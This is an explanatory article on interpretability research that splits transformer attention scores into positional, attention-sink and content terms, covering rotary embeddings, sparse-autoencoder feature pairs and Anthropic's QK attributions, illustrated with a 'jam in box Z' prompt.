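# Positional, attention-sink and content terms in decomposed attention scores

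## What are the positional, sink and content terms of an attention score?

Attention moves information from one word of a text to another in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which computes an attention score for every pair of words. The higher the score, the more information moves from the earlier word to the later one. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, want to know why a particular score is high. One approach is to split the score into a sum of terms that each have a meaning. A content term depends on what the two words represent, and a positional term depends on where they are in the text. A sink term consistently raises the score for one word or symbol, usually the first in the text, whatever it means.

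The split matters when a model has to keep track of which thing goes with which. Take this prompt, a short version of the ones that Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, gave to language models:

> The jam is in box Z, the hat is in box O. Which box is the jam in? Answer: Box

The right continuation is Z. An attention head probably attends from the final "Box" back to "Z" and copies it. It is hard to tell whether the head does this because Z is the jam's box or for some less interesting reason.

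### From tokens to attention scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Many models also put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) treats every word as one token for simplicity, and we can do the same for the jam prompt.

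Each layer of the model then adds its output to the token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. With $e_i$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $o_{\ell,i}$ for what layer $\ell$ has added there, it is

$$x_i = e_i + \sum_{\ell} o_{\ell,i}.$$

Attention layers add information from other tokens, so the vector at "Z" soon holds more than the letter Z. It can hold traces of "box", and perhaps of "jam".

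A head reads the residual stream (after a rescaling step, layer normalisation) through two learned matrices. One produces a query for the token that is doing the attending, the other a key for each token it might attend to:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j.$$

The attention score is their dot product, scaled by the square root of the head's dimension:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

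Many papers call this number the attention logit, and Serret and colleagues use "score" only for the value after exponentiation.

The softmax function turns one query's scores into positive weights that sum to one, the attention pattern:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}.$$

The sum includes only the token itself and earlier ones, because a language model that predicts the next word must not use later tokens. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, which carry the information to be moved, and adds the result to the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine how much each token's value contributes to that result.

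Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) uses this to discard any part of the score that is the same for every key. As a made-up example, suppose that from the final "Box" a head gives BOS a score of 6, "Z" a score of 3 and "O" a score of 2, and that the remaining tokens score too low to count. BOS then receives about 94% of the attention, "Z" under 5% and "O" under 2%. Without BOS, the two labels would split the attention 73% to 27%. The ratio of "Z" to "O" is about 2.7 in both cases, because it depends only on the one-point difference between their scores. A small term can therefore decide the choice between the two boxes even when a much larger term has no effect on it.

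### How position enters

The formula for the score does not include the distance between two tokens. In the first layer of a model without any position signal, both occurrences of "box" in the jam sentence would have the same key and get the same score. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) used a counterexample with repeated tokens in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* to prove that a head without a position signal cannot learn to always attend to the preceding token. Designers therefore add position explicitly, in one of two main ways.

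GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, learns one vector for each position and adds it to the embedding of the token $t_i$ that stands there:

$$x_i = e_{t_i} + p_i.$$

The residual stream then contains position as well as token information. When the head multiplies a query by a key, the products include token with token, position with position, token with position, and position with token.

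Most newer models use rotary position embedding, RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, describe it as a core component of transformers for language, vision and 3D data alike. RoPE adds nothing to the residual stream. It cuts each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the dot product the two rotations partly cancel, and only the relative distance remains:

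$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top R^{\,j-i}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

Here $R$ is the rotation for a single step. In the standard setting, its fastest pair turns by one radian per token and its slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian. Counting punctuation marks as tokens, "Z" is 18 tokens before the final "Box" and "O" is 11 tokens before it. Over that seven-token difference, the fastest pair makes more than a full turn, while the slowest barely turns.

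Su and colleagues present the decay of scores with distance as an advantage of RoPE. Barbero and colleagues object that this decay depends on queries and keys being constant vectors, which they seldom are in practice. With random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance, and for any query one can construct a key that scores highest at any chosen distance. RoPE therefore makes a positional preference possible, but the learned weights determine whether a head has one and what it is.

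In GPT-2, the positional part of a score comes from the vectors, and one can separate it out, at least in the first layer. Under RoPE, the same two vectors produce a different score at a different distance, so a description of the score must include the distance as well as the vectors. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) set out their method for attention without rotation in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, and acknowledge this dependence on distance in a footnote.

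### Features and sparse autoencoders

People can rarely interpret the raw coordinates of a residual-stream vector. Many researchers assume that the vector is a weighted sum of directions, called features, each of which stands for something recognisable, such as "a first name" or "British spelling". *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) sets out this assumption and its limits. A model can have far more features than dimensions if only a few are active at once.

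A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that learns such features from data. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_f a_f v_f + b + \varepsilon.$$

Each $v_f$ is a feature vector, and $a_f$ is how active feature $f$ is. The bias $b$ is the same vector for every token. The error $\varepsilon$ is what the dictionary does not reproduce.

Kamath and colleagues substitute this sum for $x$ on both the query and key sides and multiply out. The score becomes a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query feature and a key feature, plus terms that involve a bias or an error. Since the terms add up to the score exactly, one can sort them by size and treat the largest as an explanation. This assumes that the largest terms made the head attend to this token rather than another, which the BOS example already gives some reason to doubt.

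The bias terms can also affect which tokens a head attends to. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, Kamath and colleagues found heads in which the query-side bias interacted with name features on the key side, so that the head tended to attend to names whatever the query contained. A similar tendency to attend to single capital letters would raise the scores of "Z" and "O" alike in the jam prompt. This effect would count as content because it depends on what the key token is, but it would not indicate where the jam is.

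### Three influences that are not content

Of the influences that do not depend on meaning, plain distance is the easiest to picture. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, defines a head's positional kernel as the preference over positions that it would show if all tokens were identical. Gibson splits the keys in the first layer of GPT-2 small, approximately, into a positional part and a content part. The exponential in the softmax turns a sum of scores into a product, so the attention from position $n$ to position $i$ becomes

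$$\alpha_{ni} \approx \frac{\text{pos}_{ni}\,\text{content}_{ni}}{\sum_{j \le n} \text{pos}_{nj}\,\text{content}_{nj}}.$$

The kernel sets a baseline for each distance, and the content factor raises or lowers individual tokens relative to it. Some kernels are narrow, some fall off slowly and some are nearly flat. From the final "Box", a head with a narrow kernel would attend to "Answer" and the colon. A head with a slowly falling kernel would spread its attention more widely but still prefer "O", the nearer label, to "Z". Here the positional term favours the wrong answer. If the question had been about the hat, the same term would have favoured the right one, and an observer could have mistaken this for understanding.

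An attention sink is a token, usually BOS, that receives a great deal of attention regardless of its content. Elhage and colleagues found that some heads in small models attend to certain tokens by default when nothing in the text matches the query. The value vectors at these positions are small, so the head moves very little information. In the jam prompt, such a head would send nearly all its attention from "Box" to BOS unless some other token scored high enough to compete. The sink can also depend on position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, a September 2026 paper, examines three early heads that attend most to BOS. The value at BOS is the same for every query, but the output of these heads varies with the query's position because the amount of attention on BOS can vary with it.

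Previous-token structure consists of previous-token heads and the features they write. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. Barbero and colleagues show one in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that appears to ignore meaning altogether. In the jam prompt, it would attend from "Z" to "box", from "O" to "box" and from the final "Box" to the colon. Once it has copied information from "box" into the vectors at "Z" and "O", both carry a feature like "the last token was 'box'", which later heads can use to locate those tokens.

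An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Elhage and colleagues report that when there is no earlier occurrence, the head attends to the first token and does nothing. Kamath and colleagues traced the mechanism in a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as a token that follows "Aunt", and the model completed the text with "Sally". In the jam prompt, an induction head that treats "Box" and "box" as alike would attend from the last token to "Z", "O" and the "is" in "Which box is". This would narrow the search to a few tokens but would not distinguish one box from the other.

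Position and the sink mix with content inside single heads. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to an apostrophe only when it is the immediately preceding token, and otherwise attends to BOS. Kamath and colleagues found that the scores of the heads that linked "Aunt" to "Sally" came mainly from first-name features on the query side and title features, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side, even though the pattern looks like plain attention to the previous token. They left the role of position for later work.

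### Binding

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) describes variable binding as the ability to combine objects and relations while keeping each intact as a part of the whole. In the jam prompt, binding is whatever in the model represents that the jam goes with Z and the hat with O.

A list of active features does not show which object is in which box. If the two objects are swapped, the text begins "The hat is in box Z, the jam is in box O". The active features are still jam, hat, Z and O, but the answer is now O. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck, which have the same representation if a network merely adds the two feature vectors. One remedy they discuss is to multiply a vector by a matrix before adding it, so that "jam as the thing in this box" points in a different direction from plain "jam". Their example of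 a layer that might do this adds a transformed copy of the previous token to the current one, much as a previous-token head does. In the original jam sentence, however, "jam" is four tokens before "Z", and going back one token reaches only "box".

Lee and colleagues review three signals that could bind an object to its box. An order-ID marks an entity by its place in the order of mention. Because the jam came first, the model retrieves the first box. A lexical signal marks the box by the identity of its object, so the vector at "Z" encodes something like "goes with jam". With a reflexive signal, the model has already computed the answer at an earlier step, and the query matches Z itself. Order-IDs are similar to position but not identical, because a long remark about the weather between the two clauses would change the distance from "Z" to the final "Box" but not the order of mention.

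Swapping the jam and the hat also gives a rough test for a term in a score. The two labels stay in place, BOS is still first and "box" still precedes each label, so a pull due to distance, the sink or the previous token should stay about the same. A term that carries the binding should move its support from "Z" to "O". Kamath and colleagues listed entity binding among the things they hoped to study next with their method. Whether it can succeed depends on whether the feature pairs in a decomposed score show which object goes with which box, or mostly reflect distance, the sink and the previous token. This has to be checked in particular models and heads.

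## How does an attention score expand into pairs of features?

Once the query and the key are each written as a sum of features, a bias and an error, their product expands like $(a+b)(c+d)$, but it is less obvious which of the resulting terms can change where the head attends.

### Multiplying out

Suppose the head attends from position $i$, and $j$ is a position it might attend to. A sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream at the two positions as

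$$x_i = \sum_f a_{f,i}\, v_f + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_g a_{g,j}\, v_g + b + \varepsilon_j.$$

Both sums run over the same dictionary, and the letters $f$ and $g$ only keep the two sides apart. Some models also add a learned bias when they compute queries and keys, $b_Q$ on one side and $b_K$ on the other. These can join the autoencoder's bias, so that each side has a single bias vector:

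$$\beta_Q = W_Q b + b_Q, \qquad \beta_K = W_K b + b_K.$$

The query and the key are then

$$q_i = \sum_f a_{f,i}\, W_Q v_f + \beta_Q + W_Q\varepsilon_i, \qquad k_j = \sum_g a_{g,j}\, W_K v_g + \beta_K + W_K\varepsilon_j.$$

Each side has features, a bias and an error, so the product has nine kinds of term. Five of them involve an error. If we collect those at the end, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\Big[\sum_{f,g} a_{f,i}\,a_{g,j}\,(W_Q v_f)^\top (W_K v_g) + \sum_f a_{f,i}\,(W_Q v_f)^\top \beta_K + \sum_g a_{g,j}\,\beta_Q^\top W_K v_g + \beta_Q^\top \beta_K\Big] + \text{error terms}.$$

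Liu and Deng (2026) derive the same four terms in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, leaving out the error. The first term is a double sum over pairs of query and key features. The other three pair the query features with the key bias, the query bias with the key features, and the two biases with each other. If 100 features are active at each token, a single score has 10,000 feature pairs and 200 pairings of a feature with a bias.

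Each pair of features contributes the product of its two activations and a fixed number. The activations depend on the text, while the number depends only on the weights. In the jam prompt, the model might have a feature at the final "Box" for "wanted: the jam's box" and a feature at "Z" for "goes with the jam". If so, the number for that pair might be large and positive. A pair with a negative number lowers the score.

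Liu and Deng tested whether these fixed numbers predict attention on real text. Using only the weights, they picked out features whose query should concentrate at least 95% of its attention on ten key features in some head of the next layer. They then deleted each feature from the residual stream, on the prompt that activates it most, and measured how much that head's attention pattern changed. For comparison, they deleted a feature of similar size, active at the same token, without this concentration. Across the layers they sampled in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the median change was 43 to 2,161 times as large for the predicted features. The weights are therefore informative, at least where a feature is most active.

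### Which terms change the attention pattern

The part of a score that all keys share, $c_i$, cancels in the softmax and leaves only the part $t_{ij}$ that varies:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{c_i + t_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{c_i + t_{ij'}}} = \frac{e^{c_i}\,e^{t_{ij}}}{e^{c_i}\sum_{j'} e^{t_{ij'}}} = \frac{e^{t_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{t_{ij'}}}.$$

The vector $\beta_K$ is the same for every key. Whatever multiplies it comes from the query, and one query serves the whole row, so all the terms with the key bias belong to $c_i$ and drop out. (Rotary embeddings would turn the key bias by a different angle at each position, so this holds only without them.)

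| | Key features | Key bias | Key error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Query features** | stays | cancels | stays |
| **Query bias** | stays, as a standing preference | cancels | stays |
| **Query error** | stays | cancels | stays |

The query bias is the same for every query, but unlike the key bias, it multiplies key features that differ from token to token. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) describes the resulting term as attention that depends only on the content of the key. The bias towards names in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an example.

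Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved that the learned key bias $b_K$ is redundant, and *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) derives the same result. To check this in trained models, Namazifar et al. replaced every key bias in versions of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, with random numbers between −5 and 5. Accuracy at judging the sentiment of sentences stayed at 96.4%. Doing the same to the query biases reduced it to 70.1%, and accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.6% to 41.0%. Random numbers of that size are a crude intervention, so the drop does not measure how much the trained query bias contributes.

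Suppose a query can attend to two keys, A and B. Only A has a certain feature, and the other terms in the decomposed score are zero.

| Term | Key A | Key B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query feature with key feature | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Query bias with key feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Query feature with key bias | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Query bias with key bias | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Score** | **11** | **7** | **4** |

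The shared 7 cancels, and the remaining difference of 4 gives A about 98% of the attention. A's largest term, the 5 for the query feature with the key bias, has no effect on the result. A would receive 73% without the feature pair and 95% without the standing preference.

Some feature pairs also cancel. If a feature for "this text is in English" is equally active on every token, its pairs add the same amount to every key's score, just as a key bias does. Whether a term counts as a bias or a feature therefore depends partly on how the autoencoder divided the activations between them.

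The sign of a term can mislead for the same reason. Liu and Deng found that the average interactions between features were negative in almost every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A token with a negative score can still attract attention, because a score of −3 gets far more attention than a score of −7.

The size of each term also depends on the dictionary. Liu and Deng note that a larger dictionary may split one feature into several that share its direction. If both features in the example split into equal halves, the pair worth 3 becomes four pairs worth 0.75 each, and the standing preference becomes two terms worth 0.5 each. The top of a sorted list then looks different, even though the attention pattern has not changed.

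Measuring how much a term varies across the keys avoids the problem with constants. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) use a coarser decomposition, whose parts are the outputs of earlier heads and layers instead of autoencoder features, and score each part by the standard deviation of its contribution over the keys. To check the scores, they removed one part at a time from the input of the later attention layers and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model, the rank correlation within layers between a part's score and this drop in performance was 0.86. Some parts that scored high on a related measure still did little for the particular task. In GPT-2 small, outputs of the first layer scored high whether or not the prompt contained the task, which only a comparison with control prompts revealed.

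*Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary learning* points out that much of the variance in attention scores is irrelevant to the attention pattern, which is also a difficulty for dictionaries that learn query-key pairs directly.

### The normalisation layer

Most models normalise the residual stream before they compute queries and keys, and the expansion above left this step out. A common version, RMSNorm, divides a token's vector by its root-mean-square size $r_i$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

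$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{\gamma \odot x_i}{r_i}.$$

LayerNorm, the other common version, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and may add a bias at the end. The gain and the subtraction are linear, so they can be applied to each feature separately. The division is a problem because $r_i$ depends on all the features. When one feature becomes more active, $r_i$ usually grows and the contributions of the others shrink.

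The usual solution is to run the model on the prompt, record $r_i$ for each token, and treat it as a constant. Every feature vector at a token is then divided by the same $r_i$ and scaled by the same gain, so the terms again add up to the score. Kamath and colleagues transform their feature vectors with a linearised normalisation layer of this kind and fold the layer's bias, if it has one, into the bias term. The resulting expansion describes the score on the original prompt, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if a feature changed enough to alter $r_i$.

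Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, describe how this shared divisor lets features interfere with each other. In their example, a token's vector stores its position, its type and the type of the previous token. Even if a head reads only the position, that value has been divided by the length of the whole vector, so the other two features still affect what it reads. They trained models to do addition and then changed the norms by up to about 10%. In about 1% of cases, attention switched to a different token.

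The divisor also weakens the cancellation. The query-side divisor $r_i$ rescales the whole row, which makes the pattern sharper or flatter without reordering the keys, while the key-side divisor $r_j$ differs from key to key. A bias that the model adds after the division, such as $b_K$, still cancels exactly. But the autoencoder's bias is part of the residual stream, so the model divides it by $r_j$ and its contribution varies slightly across keys.

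In the example, suppose the shared 7 comes entirely from the autoencoder's bias on the key side, and A's divisor is 10% larger than B's. A's score drops from 11 to 10, and its share of the attention drops from 98% to 95%. Nearly two thirds of the lost point comes from terms that were supposed to cancel. The cancellation is therefore exact for biases after normalisation but only approximate for an autoencoder's bias, and the approximation gets worse as the norms of the keys spread out.

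Liu and Deng use no text, so they have no $r_i$ to record and instead normalise each feature vector as if it were alone in the residual stream. Across 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B, this produced nearly the same ranking of features as no normalisation, with average rank correlations per layer between 0.88 and 0.99. They did not compare either ranking with one that uses the model's actual normalisation, so the test does not show how much the shared divisor matters on real text.

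### QK attributions

Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic applied the expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku in July 2025 and call the resulting list of terms QK attributions. Their existing method, attribution graphs, traced how one feature influences another but took attention patterns as given. A graph could show that the model answered "B" because information came from the "B" token, but not why heads had attended to that token.

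The new method begins by finding the heads that matter. Take a feature $s$ at an earlier token and a feature $t$ in the next layer at a later token. The contribution of head $h$ to the link between them is

$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\, \alpha_h,$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the matrices with which the head computes a value and writes its output, and $\alpha_h$ is its attention from the later token to the earlier one. For heads with a large contribution, the researchers then expand the score between the two tokens. They train an autoencoder on every layer so that each link crosses only one layer of heads. Otherwise the number of possible routes from one feature to another would grow exponentially with the number of layers between them.

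One example text contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". Haiku continues with "Sue". In the attention heads responsible, "Mary" features on the query side interacted with "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle on the query side interacted with the same kind of features on the key side. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt or uncle, were weak.

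If the head compared the tokens along a single direction, each query feature and each key feature would have one strength, and every pair would contribute the product of its two strengths. Two strong pairs would then make the cross terms strong as well. Since the cross terms were weak, the head must make at least two comparisons at once. Kamath and colleagues add that even this is a heavy simplification, and that they saw several other interactions.

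One of these was the query-side bias towards names, which would raise the scores of "Sue" and the first "Mary" alike. The aunt-or-uncle pair may well do the same, because "Mary" is part of the aunt's name. The feature that distinguishes "Sue" from "Mary" is "token after 'Mary'".

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examines a multiple-choice prompt that asks in what year the Second World War ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The heads that carried the letter "B" to the end of the prompt had keys with "correct answer" features, active around option B. These features interacted with query features named "need-MCQ-answer" and also with the query bias. The heads therefore always favour correct answers, and favour them more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. Unlike the preference for names, this constant preference separates the right option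 from the wrong ones, so not every bias term is uninformative.

### Steering tests

A sorted list of terms is a hypothesis about what drove the attention. The researchers tested it by steering, or scaling a feature up or down inside the running model. In the simpler "Aunt Sally" text from the same work, they reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their keys. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts instead. The researchers had to steer 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because later heads otherwise compensate for the steered ones.

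For the multiple-choice prompt, they lowered the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to option A or C, and they report that these tests support the mechanism. They got a more detailed result from a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. In one group of heads, the pair of "yellow" on the query side and "banana" on the key side raised the score, and in another group it lowered the score. The pair of "red" and "banana" had the opposite effect in each group. Replacing some of the "yellow" feature with "red" on the query side alone shifted the attention of both groups in the expected directions and changed the answer from yes to no.

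Anthropic's November 2025 update describes a case where a negative feature pair matters. Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent preceded the question. The "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the right option in about 93% of cases. In the heads that select answers, a refusal feature on the query side now interacted negatively with harm-detection features on the key side, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random feature pairs. Reducing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, even when the reduction applied only to the queries of some middle-layer heads.

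The rule about row constants also applies here. If both options carried the harm features equally, the negative pair would lower both scores by the same amount and could not favour the wrong option. To do that, it has to lower the right option's score more. Consistent with this, accuracy rose to 81% when the researchers increased the harm feature on the wrong option, but reducing it on the right option did not reliably help. They note that harm detection may be spread over many features, and that the refusal feature also interacts with the autoencoder's error in ways they have not worked out.

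### Limits of the method

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that QK attributions explain attention scores, while the attention pattern depends on how those scores compete. The list of feature pairs for option B doesn't show why option A received less attention. The method can produce a list for A too, but someone has to compare the two by hand and can miss an important negative term. The formula also leaves out rotary position.

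Error terms can hide the inputs altogether. In the multiple-choice case, Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" features back to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error terms kept them from following how information from the question reached the option. In a review of attribution graphs with researchers from several organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that errors often block the important parts of a circuit. At the time, nobody had reproduced the extension to attention on open models.

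A list of terms for one prompt also doesn't establish a general rule. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studies a head in Haiku that attends from the second part of a year to the first, for instance from "776" to "1" in 1776. The attributions paired a feature for the suffix with a feature for "1", which suggested that the head would handle every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried all the years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that did not show up in the attributions.

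Luger and colleagues returned to a head that selects multiple-choice answers and found that it plays a similar role in sentiment classification and dialogue. The features differ from case to case, but the key-side features share the rough meaning "this is the relevant content". The head's key matrix maps them close together even though they are almost orthogonal in the residual stream. The researchers still lack a description precise enough to test.

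This breadth may explain a finding that otherwise counts against the "correct answer" account. *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares prompts that put the question before the options with prompts that put it after them. When the options come first, a model cannot mark an option as correct while reading it, because it has not yet seen the question. Three Llama 3 models, each tested on a kind of question that suited it, still answered at least 90% of the questions correctly in both formats and used almost the same heads in both. The post includes the caveat that the same heads could work differently in the two formats, and a head that accepts many kinds of "relevant content" could do this.

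The jam prompt has the second format. The labels "Z" and "O" come before the question "Which box is the jam in?", so neither can carry a feature for "correct answer". "Z" can carry some trace of the jam, and the difference between the two labels would have to come from a feature pair that connects this trace to the question.

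## How much do relative position and the previous token shape the score?

Even if "Z" contains some information about the jam, a head that prefers nearby tokens may attend to "O" instead. Measuring how much distance contributes to a score requires separating it from the tokens' content. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the two can almost be separated. Rotary embeddings multiply distance and content together, so an exact separation isn't possible, although some heads come close.

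### The first layer of GPT-2

In the first layer, a token's vector is the sum of its embedding and a position vector. Its key would be a sum too, if the model did not normalise the vector first. With $d$ for the number of coordinates in the vector, the key of token $t_i$ at position $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{W_K(e_{t_i}+p_i)}{\lVert e_{t_i}+p_i\rVert}.$$

The numerator splits into content and position, but the length in the denominator depends on both. For a query at position $n$, Gibson approximates the key by

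$$k_i \approx \sqrt{d}\,\frac{W_K(e_{t_i}+p_n)}{\lVert e_{t_i}+p_n\rVert} + \sqrt{d}\,\frac{W_K(p_i-p_n)}{\sqrt{\lVert p_i\rVert^2+C^2}}.$$

The first part is the key the token would have at the query's position, so it does not depend on $i$. The second part is roughly the change in the key when the token moves from the query's position to position $i$. It does not depend on the actual token because it uses a constant $C$, a typical length for a token embedding.

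The approximation works because token embeddings and position vectors in GPT-2 small are nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities below 0.15, and because the length of the position vectors changes slowly with position. The second part is also close to zero near the query, and most heads in this layer put most of their attention on the previous 50 tokens, so errors in the second part have little effect on the tokens that receive the most attention.

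Multiplying the query by this key gives a sum of two scores. The softmax exponentiates this sum, which turns it into the product of the kernel and a content factor. If the kernel gives "O" twice the weight of "Z", then "Z" gets more attention only if its content factor is more than twice that of "O". Its content score must therefore be higher by more than ln 2, or about 0.7.

Gibson measured the error by comparing the approximate attention pattern with the true one in six heads, on 100 texts from a collection of web pages. The approximation typically moved about 5% of the attention to different positions. All six heads spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content, so the figure is weak evidence about the other six heads in the layer, some of which are much more local. It also measures how well the sum fits, not how much of the sum comes from position.

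The kernels in this layer are local, slowly decaying or uniform. In principle every query token could have its own kernel, because the kernel comes from the product of the query with the second part of the key. Gibson found that the kernels depend only weakly on the query token and keep roughly the same shape as the query moves along the text, so it is reasonable to speak of a head as having one kernel.

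Content has some effect even in these heads. Three of the six emphasise common function words to varying degrees, so a text with an unusual number of them, such as a computer program, changes how much attention the remaining tokens get. This effect is a content term, but it would not help a head find a particular word such as "jam".

The split is accurate enough to use in further calculations. With some further approximations, Gibson combined the six heads into a formula for what they contribute to individual neurons in the same layer. For the neurons most sensitive to the surrounding text, the formula's predictions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contributions over 1,000 texts. One of these neurons distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

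Gibson leaves deeper layers to future work. The first layer adds outputs that depend on both token and position, so by the second layer the residual stream is no longer the sum of one known token vector and one known position vector. For instance, a previous-token head writes information about the token at position $i-1$ into position $i$. One could estimate a position vector by averaging over many texts, but the remainder would still mix the token's own content with information about neighbouring tokens.

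The separation is easier in some other models than in GPT-2. Google's T5 and the ALiBi scheme add to each score a number that depends only on the distance between the two tokens, and the softmax of these numbers is the kernel. Rotary embeddings have no such term.

### Distance under rotation

The usual way to look for a positional part in a rotary model is to start from averages. Let $\mu_Q$ and $\mu_K$ be a head's average query and average key before rotation, taken over a large body of text. Each query and key is then its average plus a deviation:

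$$q_i = \mu_Q + u_i, \qquad k_j = \mu_K + w_j.$$

With $\Delta = i - j$ for the distance between the tokens, the score multiplies out to

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;s_{ij} = \mu_Q^\top R^{-\Delta}\mu_K + u_i^\top R^{-\Delta}\mu_K + \mu_Q^\top R^{-\Delta}w_j + u_i^\top R^{-\Delta}w_j.$$

The first term contains no information about the two particular tokens. Each rotary pair $m$ turns by an angle $\theta_m$ per token, and if $\phi_m$ is the angle from the average query to the average key in that pair, the term is a sum of cosines:

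$$\mu_Q^\top R^{-\Delta}\mu_K = \sum_m \lVert\mu_{Q,m}\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{K,m}\rVert\,\cos(\theta_m\Delta-\phi_m).$$

The term that depends only on distance is the closest rotary equivalent of a positional kernel. The other three terms depend on distance and on one or both of the tokens.

| Term | Depends on | Role if there were no rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Average query, average key | Distance | Cancels in the softmax |
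| Query deviation, average key | Distance and query token | Cancels in the softmax |
| Average query, key deviation | Distance and key token | Standing preference for some keys |
| Query deviation, key deviation | Distance and both tokens | Match between the two tokens |

Without rotation, the first two terms would be the same for every key and cancel, as the key bias does. With rotation, they differ from key to key, and none of the four terms cancels automatically. The second term acts like an extra positional kernel that differs for each query.

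The fourth term is where a match between the question and the jam would appear, and distance can distort it badly. Suppose the query's component for finding the jam lines up exactly with the trace of the jam at "Z" in one rotary pair, and this match would add 3 to the score at distance zero. If that pair is the slowest one, the match still adds 3 at the actual distance of 18 tokens. If it is the fastest, which turns by one radian per token, the match adds $3\cos 18$, or about 2.0. With three more tokens before the question, it would add $3\cos 21$, or about −1.6, so the same match would lower the score of the right box.

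Gibson describes a more extreme possibility, in which a rotary head might prefer one token over another at even positions and reverse the preference at odd ones, or even act as an induction head at odd positions and do something else at even ones. One could not describe the function of such a head without mentioning position. A preliminary look at the Pythia models did not rule this out. *LLM Biases* (2026) also notes that distance and content are entangled in the exact rotary score, and uses a simplified score to study position by itself.

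### What the average vectors predict

The less a head's queries and keys vary, the better the first term alone describes it. *Precomputing the Future-Offset Average in TriAttention* (2026) reports that queries and keys in Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 cluster tightly around nonzero centres that hardly move between positions or inputs. *TriAttention* (2026), a method for compressing the keys and values that a model stores during long reasoning, replaces queries and keys with these centres. The score then depends only on the distance between tokens, and how it varies with distance shows whether the head attends more to near or distant tokens.

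A large average can, however, produce a term that barely changes from one key to the next, so tight clusters do not mean that distance decides where a head attends. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) gives an example from Phi-1, a small Microsoft model for writing code. In one of its heads, the sum of cosines correctly predicts a band of attention on the nearest tokens. The pair with the largest average vectors turns less than half a circle over the model's full context of 2,048 tokens, and its term starts at about −35 before scaling.

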